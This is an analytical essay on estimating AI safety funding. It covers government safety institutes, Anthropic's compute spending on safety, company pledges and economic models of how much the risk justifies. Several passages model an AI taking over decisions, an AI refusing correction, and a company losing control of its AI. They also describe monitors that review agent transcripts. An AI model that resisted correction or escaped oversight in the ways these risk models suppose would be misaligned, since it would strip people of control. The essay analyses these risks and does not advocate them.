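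Some announcements repeat earlier promises. In 2018 the European Commission set a goal of at least €1 billion a year for AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe between 2021 and 2027. It later presented the same figure, from the same programmes, as a milestone of a new strategy. Adding the two announcements together would count the same money twice and give a total of €2 billion a year.

The European Court of Auditors recommended in 2024 that the Commission tag AI funding in the same way across all programmes. The Commission refused because of the cost and effort, and the member states' governments backed the refusal. Tagging only the largest awards would probably cover most of the money without the work of tagging every small regional project. But a general AI tag wouldn't show how much goes to safety. A grant to make a factory robot faster and a grant to stop it injuring people would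 both carry the same tag.

### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute received £240 million in the government's 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for the three years to 2028–29 and capital budgets for the four years to 2029–30, both starting in 2026–27. The UK treats research and development as capital spending, so either period could apply:

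£240 million ÷ 3 years = £80 million a year

£240 million ÷ 4 years = £60 million a year

The lower figure looks more likely. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million a year, or £60 million at $1.33 to the pound.

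In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't specify the spending period. If the money starts in 2027–28 and ends when the earlier funding does, it adds £60 million a year for two years or £40 million a year for three. The institute would then have between £100 million and £140 million in 2027–28.

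The institute's spending has also become harder to track over time. A government reorganisation in July 2026 moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Computer Weekly reported, and moved the main research funder to a different department. Funding for both would disappear from the old department's budget even without any cuts.

The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025–26, according to DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). Dividing £60 million by 100 gives £600,000 per person, but the budget also has to pay for computing, and the institute lists separate policy, operations and strategy teams. Using £600,000 as the cost of one researcher would therefore make any later estimate of need too high.

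The institute spends some of its budget on research grants. It leads the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control and also receives money from companies and philanthropies. The institute's contribution is already in its own budget, and a philanthropic partner's share may already be in a count of foundations. The institute's grants also appear in Manifund's Trace database, so its budget and Trace's total overlap.

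The American figure is much smaller, and sources describe it slightly differently. The budget allows CAISI "up to" $10 million, while the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for full NIST funding the following year, describes the $10 million as allocated. The letter includes that sum in the $55 million for NIST's AI work, so adding the two would count it twice. That leaves at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work, and some of that money belongs in a broad count because it funds testing and security.

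The centre may not have spent its full allowance. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The Associated Press also reports staff departures and calls the unit "tiny" without giving a headcount. At a loaded cost of $400,000 per person, $10 million would pay for at most 25 people, though NIST could lend it more staff. Keyword searches for "AI" or "safety" can miss the centre because its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, contains neither term.

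The centre may receive more money. In June 2026 a US House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). But authorising a sum only gives permission to provide it, so a count of budgets should leave the money out until Congress passes a separate spending law.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission and has no separate accounts. An estimator has to add up its staff posts and outside contracts from the Commission's wider budget. Counting only the contracts would miss most of the enforcement staff.

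### Research programmes with "AI" or "security" in the name

Large national research programmes are easy to mistake for safety spending. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI from 2026 to 2030, or £400 million a year. The announcement, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, gives examples such as a system that detects railway faults and a collection of brain scans for medical trials, neither of which is research on making AI safe. The £1.6 billion also includes work the funder does for the science department, so the same project could appear in both organisations' budgets.

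The British government's October 2026 package shows how much depends on the label. Its "AI Security" list comes to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems
- £60 million for cyber defence, also using AI

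Only the institute's £120 million, or 29%, clearly pays for studying the risks of AI systems. The other projects mostly use AI to defend against threats, some of which AI may make worse. A broad count could reasonably include them, while a strict count might include only the part of the biosecurity money aimed at AI-assisted attacks, if the government publishes that figure separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits belong with company contributions rather than government spending. Their stated value presumably reflects what the companies charge customers rather than what it costs to run the models, so they should be counted at a lower value if the costs are known.

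The package includes £10 million a year for studying how AI will change jobs. This small item is easier to use because the Treasury gives it as a yearly sum, but it counts as safety spending only under a broad definition.

### Education and public consultation

Most public money for AI education goes to teaching people to use AI. The UK's TechFirst programme has £187 million to bring digital skills and AI into classrooms, support graduates and train specialists, or about £47 million a year if it runs for four years. The department's description of the programme covers careers and economic growth but not the risks of advanced AI. A related scheme aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030.

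The share method is the only practical one here. If lessons on AI's dangers and limits took up 5% of TechFirst, safety education would get about £2.3 million a year. The 5% is invented, but an estimator could replace it by sampling the course materials. Counting the whole £47 million would overstate Britain's spending on safety education, because it would include lessons on skills such as writing prompts.

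Spending on public consultation is harder to see, because most of it is officials' time. DSIT says that an AI tool for sorting responses saved £200,000 and 2,418 hours of staff time on three consultations. That is roughly £67,000 and 800 hours per consultation, for only part of the analysis. Writing the questions, reaching people who don't normally respond and holding public meetings all cost extra. Still, a few consultations on AI each year would probably cost far less than a safety institute, unless a government paid for large citizens' assemblies.

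An analyst could estimate government spending on AI consultations by listing a year's consultations, asking each department how many staff hours they took, and multiplying by the hourly cost. The analyst could then add contracts with polling firms and event organisers, using procurement records.

### Regulators and international bodies

AI regulation is spread across agencies with broader responsibilities. Stanford HAI counted 58 AI-related federal regulations in the US in 2025, from bodies including the Commerce Department and the White House. The officials who wrote them also worked on other things, and their salaries come from general budgets. In Britain, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office get much of their income from fees that companies pay, so government departments' budgets show only part of what these regulators spend.

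Spending on AI regulation should count if it helps to write or enforce rules against harm from AI. Some of this spending is instead meant to reduce regulation. For example, a December 2025 executive order told the US Department of Justice to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers work on AI rules full-time, but their funding should not count as spending on safety regulation.

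For international bodies, an estimator has to count either what governments contribute or what the bodies spend. The UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The Secretary-General has to prepare a cost estimate when a UN resolution would require new spending, and that estimate is a good starting point. Voluntary contributions from governments and foundations come on top of the regular budget.

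Even a complete UN budget would understate the cost of cooperation, because governments pay their own negotiators and countries that host AI summits usually pay for much of the event. Scientists may also contribute time that their universities pay for. It seems best to list these contributions separately, at an estimated value, because a cash budget for 2030 won't cover them unless somebody starts paying for them.

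### Putting the figures on a yearly basis

At $1.33 to the pound, the British institute's original settlement and the American centre's ceiling add up to about $90 million to $116 million a year. That is 16% to 21% of the $566 million Manifund lists for philanthropic funders in 2025, and less than a tenth of even the low estimate for 2026. Other governments' institutes and safety grants within general science budgets would raise the public total, perhaps by a lot. But counting the $5.9 billion of US awards as safety spending would wrongly suggest that the US government alone outspends philanthropy by ten to one.

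The rows in the table can't be added together because they differ in currency, year and scope, and some overlap. The regulation figure is an upper limit, because it includes a lot of unrelated work. None of the entries is money paid out. Counting payments requires final accounts and transaction records, which appear later and often in less detail.

| Category | Item | Period | Yearly amount | Status | Scope and assumptions |
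|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | UK AI Security Institute, 2025 settlement | From 2026–27 | £60–80 million | Budgeted | Strict; four or three years |
| Research | UK AI Security Institute, October 2026 addition | From 2027–28 | £40–60 million | Committed | Strict; start date and length assumed |
| Research | US centre for testing AI models | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Budgeted | Strict |
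| Research | Other AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2026 | At least $45 million | Budgeted | Partly broad safety |
| Research | UK study of AI and jobs | From the 2026 Budget | £10 million | Committed | Broad |
| Research | UK Research and Innovation | 2026–2030 | £400 million | Committed | AI of all kinds |
| Research | US federal contracts and grants | 2024 | $5.9 billion | Committed | AI of all kinds |
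| Research | Horizon Europe and Digital Europe | 2021–2027 | At least €1 billion | Target only | AI of all kinds |
| Education | UK TechFirst programme | From 2025 | About £47 million | Committed | Digital skills; four years assumed |
| Regulation | UK heading shared by AI, Ofcom, the privacy regulator and broadband | 2025–26 | Less than £347 million | Budgeted | Mostly unrelated to AI safety |
| International cooperation | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | From 2025 | Not estimated | – | Broad |

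## Estimating what AI companies spend on safety

AI companies may spend more on safety than all the field's philanthropic funders together, but outsiders know less about this money than about any other part of the baseline. Company accounts have lines for research, computing and sales, but not for safety. Safety costs are also hard to separate from other costs, even in principle. For example, an engineer who stops a model from inventing medical advice makes it both safer and easier to sell, so it is unclear how much of the engineer's salary to count as safety spending.

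An estimator can work from staff, computing or public pledges:

- staff cost = safety staff × loaded cost per person
- computing cost = computing bill × research's share of the bill × safety's share of research computing
- outside support = value of a pledge ÷ number of years × fraction delivered

An estimate of a company's safety spending should add staff and computing costs, as long as the loaded cost of staff excludes the computing that researchers use. It should add pledges only where they support people outside the company, because computing promised to the company's own safety team is already included in its computing costs.

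### Counting staff

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 164 employees. Outside guesses at the size of its safety team ran from 10 to 40 people, at a loaded cost of about $600,000 each. Suppose the low figure covers only people researching catastrophic risks, while the high one adds people who test models before release and block misuse:

narrow: 10 × $600,000 = $6 million a year

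wide: 40 × $600,000 = $24 million a year

An even wider definition would count Anthropic's whole workforce, on the grounds that its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". This would give $98 million for 2023, sixteen times the narrow figure, but it is too broad because it includes people who sell subscriptions. Job titles aren't a reliable guide either. Someone who spends one day a week on safety should count as a fifth of a person, and usually only the company knows who these people are.

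Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that August that its staff working on the long-term risks of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. At $600,000 each, that is a drop from $18 million to under $10 million within months. Anthropic is much larger than it was in 2023, so its old figures illustrate the method but shouldn't go into a baseline for 2026.

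A newer problem with estimating spending from headcount is that AI systems now do part of the work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If AI is also taking on more of the safety research, estimates based on headcount miss a growing share of the spending, because it goes to computing instead of salaries.

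### Computing, and where Anthropic's accounts stop

Companies selling shares in the US have to publish audited annual accounts, so Anthropic's filing is better evidence than leaks or press estimates. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim statements are unaudited, which makes the most recent figures weaker evidence.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free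 users.

Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and says that it assesses this pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor can confirm the total, but the accounts don't include a figure for safety.

The missing number has to come from the company's own estimate. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research and development computing from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The table below combines this share with the half-year bill, doubled to cover a full year ($17.89 billion). One row treats all computing not used to serve paying customers as research. The other uses 60%, a published estimate for Anthropic in 2025 that Gan cites. The 3% and 9% columns are included only to show how much the results depend on that one week's figure.

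| Research's share of the computing bill | Safety at 3% of research | Safety at 6% | Safety at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $322 million | $644 million | $966 million |
| 73% | $392 million | $784 million | $1,175 million |

Both central figures exclude salaries, yet they exceed the $566 million that Manifund lists for philanthropic funders in 2025. They may be too low for 2026 as a whole, because $5.56 billion of the half-year bill fell in the second quarter. If OpenAI and Google each spend as much, which nobody outside those companies can check, the three companies together would spend more than even the high estimate for philanthropy in 2026.

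The 6% figure is less reliable than the computing bill because it is based on best-effort labels, as Gan notes, and on a single week that may be unusual. For example, if safety uses 6 of 100 units of computing and a large training run adds another 50, safety's share falls to 4% even though it still uses 6 units.

Price changes can instead make safety work appear to grow when it hasn't. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones. If it pays more for the same chips, the formula gives a higher figure for safety spending even when researchers run the same experiments. Also recording chip-hours would avoid this problem.

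Computing is also a poor guide to effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so safety's share of researchers could be well above 6%. The research figure may also leave out computing that protects systems already in use. One Anthropic monitoring system analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. A broad count of safety spending should include the cost of running both.

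The largest figures in the coverage, Anthropic's total compute commitments, are the least useful for estimating safety spending. The reported total rose from $518 billion in September (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*) to up to $567 billion in October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By November it was $895.4 billion, including deals signed after the end of September. Taking 6% of that gives $54 billion, which is meaningless as an annual safety budget because the commitments stretch over about two decades and much of the computing will serve customers.

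The method is harder to apply to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is unclear how much of Google DeepMind's computing supports Google's core business rather than frontier AI. It is also debatable whether to include the computing that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for customers. Epoch AI publishes a spending breakdown for Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, but couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Applying Anthropic's 6% to the whole industry therefore means guessing both other companies' safety share and the total it applies to.

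### Pledges and delivery

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to keeping superintelligent AI under control. This was probably the largest safety pledge any company had made, but it is hard to convert into a yearly sum. It could mean using a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or spreading the 20% over four years, at 5% a year. The pledge would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing as the company added more. If its computing doubled every year, the 2023 stock would be an eighth of the total by 2026, and a fifth of that stock would be only 2.5% of the total.

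OpenAI appears to have delivered far less than it pledged, however the pledge is interpreted. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never provided the 20% and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Nobody has published usage records showing how much compute the team got, so a baseline for those years shouldn't count the pledge at close to its full value.

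Pledges to outside researchers are easier to check because someone else receives the money, but often only the combined total from several backers is published. Britain's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but Manifund found no published amount for any single backer. It is best to count the fund once, as a whole, rather than try to split it between companies and philanthropists.

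### Valuing gifts in kind

Many company pledges now consist of computing rather than money. Nvidia, for example, pledged the UK $250 million of computing time over five years, or $50 million a year if spread evenly.

There are at least three ways to value such a gift: the donor's list price, the donor's cost of providing it, and the amount it saves the recipient. Savings are the right measure for a funding gap, since the gap concerns what researchers would still have to pay for. In an invented case, they could rent equivalent chips elsewhere for 70% of Nvidia's price and would use 80% of the allocation:

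$50 million × 0.7 × 0.8 = $28 million a year

An even split over five years may also be too simple. If the chips aren't replaced as newer ones come out, an hour on them will save researchers less money in 2030 than it does today.

A laboratory with plenty of chips but too few researchers still has a funding gap, because donated computing can't be used to pay salaries. An estimator should therefore subtract the value of donated computing only from the computing part of the need. The estimator should also price the donation and the need in the same way, because overvaluing the donation would make the gap look smaller than it is.

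Credits for using AI models, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a British biosecurity laboratory, are harder to value because no other seller offers the same model. The price of the cheapest model that could do the same job is a reasonable estimate of their value.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's third-quarter results include $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its programme to match donations. This accounting cost for gifts of shares doesn't mean that charities spent $2 billion in those three months or that the money went to AI safety. Any of it that does reach safety groups may later appear in a count of philanthropic grants, so it is safer to leave the charge out of company spending and count the grants when they are made.

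### Safety work that also sells products

Sceptics object that counting everything a company calls safety inflates the baseline. Business customers want models that follow instructions, keep data private and don't embarrass them, so much of this work would happen even if nobody worried about catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, finds that it treats most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has good reason to write that way for investors, but the filing still suggests that commercial motives explain part of the spending.

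The reply is that the effect of safety spending matters more than its purpose. If a company makes its models refuse to help with biological weapons because a scandal would hurt sales, the refusals protect people just as well, and no foundation has to pay for them. For a gap estimate, this reply is persuasive. Suppose the need includes $30 million for defences against misuse, and companies already spend $30 million on them for commercial reasons. Leaving that spending out of the baseline would produce a $30 million gap that doesn't exist. Excluding what companies would have paid for anyway makes sense only if the estimate of need excludes it too.

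Judging spending by its effect can also lower the estimate, though nobody has a good way to work out by how many dollars. Legitimate safety research sometimes makes models more capable, as Gan points out, and the added capability may bring new risks.

Anthropic says in its filing that it has delayed releases and limited access to models so that safety measures could keep up. The lost sales may be a real cost of safety, but they aren't spending and don't fund any research, so they don't belong in the baseline.

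### What the White House accord could make measurable

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams should make sure the controls work, independent auditors should assess them, and a board committee should oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord doesn't set an amount of computing for safety research.

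Companies could improve the estimates by publishing the headcount and budget of the internal teams that check their controls, and the fees they pay outside auditors. This would reveal little about their products. The figures would cover only the checking of controls, though, and would exclude most safety researchers.

Auditors could also test how companies label their computing by taking a random sample of jobs labelled as safety and checking what each one did. If a fifth were ordinary product work, and no safety work had been labelled as something else, Anthropic's 6% would fall to 4.8%.

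There is some precedent for this kind of access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further, with a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, where they would monitor figures including the allocation of computing.

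Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports doubts about whether such evaluators are independent, since some have close ties to the industry and share its funders. She also reports that the complexity of AI systems and the number of agents at work will make real-time auditing extremely difficult. Checking a yearly spending figure is much easier, because auditors can work from payroll and computing records after the fact. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, would be a good place to publish the number of safety staff in full-time equivalents, the chip-hours used, the price paid for them, and the definition of safety used for all three.

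## Deriving the need from the size of the risk

The other half of a gap estimate is the need, which economists usually derive from how likely AI is to kill people, how much a society would pay to avoid those deaths, and how much spending can reduce the risk. The best-known calculation supports spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it appears to undercount the cost, and correcting this changes the answer a lot.

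### From Covid to the value of a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the US response to Covid, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The country gave up nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If giving up 4% of GDP was a reasonable response to Covid, spending a similar amount on AI risk doesn't seem absurd.

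Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. The 0.3% is also the death rate after people had changed their behaviour, so it excludes the deaths those changes prevented.

The value of a statistical life is a firmer starting point. US regulators put it at about $10 million, which isn't the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The same rate gives a value for removing a 1% risk:

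1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000. But it is a one-off sum, and spread over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of GDP. It is also the maximum people would pay to remove the whole risk. To set a budget, Jones needs to know how far spending can reduce the risk.

### The model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and making extinction less likely. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of several years. The person chooses spending *x* to

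maximise u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

Here *y* is income, *c* is consumption and u(c) is the wellbeing it brings. V is the wellbeing of the rest of the person's life after the danger has passed, β discounts it because it lies in the future, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction. Spending more lowers consumption now but makes it likelier that there will be a later. The risk function is

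δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk is δ₀ with no spending and falls to (1 − φ)δ₀ with unlimited spending, because money can remove only a share φ of it. N is the number of people who each spend *x*, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. Jones derives α by imagining that the country spends an entire year's GDP on the problem and asking what share ξ of the removable risk would disappear. If the period lasts T years, αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

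Wellbeing follows a standard formula, u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, and θ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At θ = 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
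| φ | Share of the risk that money can remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| T | Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5–20 |
| V/u′(y) | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| β | Discount factor for the period, at 1% a year | 0.99^T | Follows from T |
| θ | How quickly extra consumption loses value | 2 | Fixed |
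| y, N | Income per person and population | 1 | Fixed |

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by US consumption of about $56,000 a person. Jones lowers it because he assumes the risk would materialize in ten years, when a 40-year-old who now has 40 years to live would have 30 left. That brings the figure down to 135, and discounting at 1% a year reduces it to about 122.

The best choice is the point where another dollar spent on safety does as much good as another dollar of consumption. Writing *s* for the share of GDP spent each year, this happens when

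e^(αNs) = αN × φ × δ₀ × 122 × (1 − s)²

In the baseline, αN is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, so the terms before the bracket multiply to 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 4.23. At s = 0.158, both sides equal about 3.0. Optimal spending is therefore 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk to 0.5% also halves the 4.23 and reduces optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP a year.

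Optimal spending is zero if the initial risk is low enough. At s = 0 the left side equals 1, so spending is worthwhile only if the product of the terms on the right exceeds 1. That requires an initial risk above 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24%. Jones also gives a simpler test that replaces 6.93 with 5, which raises the threshold to about 0.33%.

Jones varies one assumption at a time, and the optimum stays above 5% of GDP in every case. It is lowest, at 5.9%, when spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and highest, at 29.5%, when the calculation includes the welfare of one future generation. More effective spending can lower the optimum because less of it is needed. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimum falls from 15.8% to 12.5%.

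Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain value at random from the range in the table. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best amount to spend was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. It fell between zero and 1% in only 1.8% of them. Every safety budget anyone has seriously proposed is in that range, so the model doesn't help much in choosing between, say, $2 billion and $20 billion.

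One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school. That is nearly 170 times what Manifund expects philanthropic funders to give in 2026. The baseline optimum would be about $4.9 trillion. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still claims that at least 1% of GDP can be justified in most scenarios, but the August 2025 slides end with Jones calling it "straightforward" to justify a third of 1%, or $100 billion.

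### Counting the cost for all ten years

Under the effectiveness assumption in the August slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth 0.25% × $10 million = $25,000 to the average American. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, so the spending would cost far more than it is worth. Yet the baseline optimum costs even more, at 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP.

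The March 2025 draft seems to reach this result because its formula uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. Including all ten years of cost divides the right side of the equation by ten. The baseline value then falls from 4.23 to 0.42, which is below 1, so the optimal spending is zero. The threshold for spending anything rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.

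Even with the cost counted in full, a high enough risk still justifies a large budget in the model. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP if the chance of extinction is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%, the same answers as before but at ten times the risk. Those two risks are the medians from the survey of AI researchers, although its questions didn't limit the danger to the next ten years. Valuing one future generation, as Jones does in one variation, also brings the optimum back to about 5% of GDP at a risk of 1%.

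But the corrected model no longer supports the claim that a 1% risk justifies huge spending on selfish grounds alone. The simulations would also return zero far more often than a third of the time, because the main version never draws a risk above 2%. Anyone quoting "1% of GDP" as the need should say which risk it assumes and whose lives it counts.

### What the first billion buys

The effectiveness assumption is the model's weakest part. No country has spent a year's GDP on making AI safe, and no study could show what that would achieve. Jones's July 2025 slides list the evidence on how effective such spending is as an open question. Real decisions involve sums thousands of times smaller, for which the estimated benefit depends on the shape of the effectiveness curve near zero spending.

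Under Jones's function, the share of removable risk that spending removes is

1 − (1 − ξ)^(Ts)

One billion dollars a year is about 0.0032% of a $31 trillion economy. Over ten years, that comes to $10 billion, or 0.032% of a year's GDP, which would remove about 0.022% of the removable risk (1 − 0.5^0.00032). The chance of extinction would fall from 1% to 0.9999%. A second billion a year would reduce the risk by almost exactly as much as the first, because the curve is nearly straight at this scale.

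Returns to most research diminish faster than in Jones's formula, because a field with little money can fund its most promising people and problems first, and later money goes to weaker projects. A curve with steeper diminishing returns would have the early money achieve more and the late money less. Replacing Ts in the formula with its square root gives one such curve. This curve is invented, but it agrees with Jones's at the one point Jones specifies, where spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk.

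| | Jones's curve | Steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| Removable risk removed by a full year's GDP | 50% | 50% |
| Removable risk removed by $1 billion a year for ten years | 0.022% | 1.2% |
| Optimum with the cost counted as in the draft | 15.8% of GDP | 8.6% of GDP |
| Optimum with all ten years of cost counted | Zero | 0.34% of GDP |

The two curves differ by a factor of about 55 on the question a funder would ask. Steeper diminishing returns nearly halve the optimal spending if the cost is counted as Jones does, because the last dollars achieve so little. But if the cost is counted in full, they raise the optimum from zero to about $106 billion a year, because the first dollars achieve so much that some spending is worthwhile however small the risk.

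The amount is still very sensitive to the risk. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the steeper curve gives about $1.3 billion a year, which is one-eightieth of the amount at 1% and close to the low estimate of philanthropic giving in 2026. Depending on the risk they assume, people who accept the rest of the calculation could conclude that AI safety already has enough money or that it needs a hundred billion dollars more.

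Evidence about what small sums achieve would help more than further work on the value of life. Researchers could use past grants to check whether doubling a lab's budget doubled the number of useful results or raised it by half. This would show how quickly returns fall at current levels of spending, though it wouldn't measure extinction risk.

### What a planner would give up

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner who cares about human welfare far into the future, and work out how much consumption the planner would sacrifice to make AI safe. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips people of control. They break it into four parts:

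p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The probability that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people is p₁. The chance that such an AI takes over the main decisions is p₂, and the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start is p₃. The chance that an AI with good goals goes wrong later and won't accept correction is p₄. If all four are 50%, the risk is 12.5% from an AI whose goals conflict from the start plus 6.25% from one that goes wrong later, or about 19%.

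The planner compares two futures. In the good one, AI makes the economy grow by as much as 30% a year and nobody dies of it. In the other, growth is just as fast but extinction is possible. The willingness to pay is the share of consumption that people could give up every year, forever, in the safe future and still be no worse off than in the risky one. With logarithmic utility (θ = 1), this is

willingness to pay = 1 − e^(−ρ(W_safe − W_risky))

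where W is total discounted welfare and ρ is the yearly discount rate. The table uses a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%.

| Danger avoided | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction 100 years after an AI takeover | 92% |
| 10% chance of extinction at takeover | 87.5% |
| 10% chance at takeover, then a 10% chance 50 years later | 93.9% |
| 1% chance at takeover, then a 1% chance 50 years later | 25% |

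Even in the last case, the willingness to pay stays above 10% for every combination of growth and discounting that Growiec and Prettner try. They regard θ = 1 as conservative and consider higher values more realistic. At those higher values, the planner would give up almost all consumption or prefer not to build the AI. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28% in exchange for 30% growth.

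The 0.28% figure is sensitive to how far people's consumption today exceeds the level at which life stops being worth living. The published results match a calculation in which people consume about 47,000 times that level, which leaves almost nothing for growth to improve. If they consume only 100 times that level, the tolerable risk rises to about 6%. The willingness to pay changes less, falling from the 87.5% in the table to about 77%.

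Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". Their model puts an extremely high value on safety but doesn't show that spending can achieve it. A patient might give up 90% of their income for a certain cure, but a hospital couldn't use that figure to decide how much to spend on a trial with a small chance of success. The model's percentages are an upper limit on what a perfect remedy would be worth. Since the model has no equivalent of Jones's ξ, they can't be used as the need in a gap estimate.

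### The need as a share of computing

Gan measures the need in computing power instead of money. In Gan's model, an AI company starts with 45% of its chips serving customers, 50% making its AI more capable and 5% making it safer. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top experts.

In the main scenario, the company has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI during those 18 months. The danger grows as the models become more capable, but knowledge from safety research proportionally reduces all later danger. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, because the company learns by observing its own models. The other half grows with the square root of the computing used for safety research. Doubling safety research's share of computing from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

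Gan then limits how much customers may lose. In the main case, they give up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. With that loss, the company can raise safety's share of its computing to a constant 14.8%, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing on safety and gradually returns to 5%, the chance falls to 51% and customers lose no more than before. If the chance of catastrophe is initially 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%.

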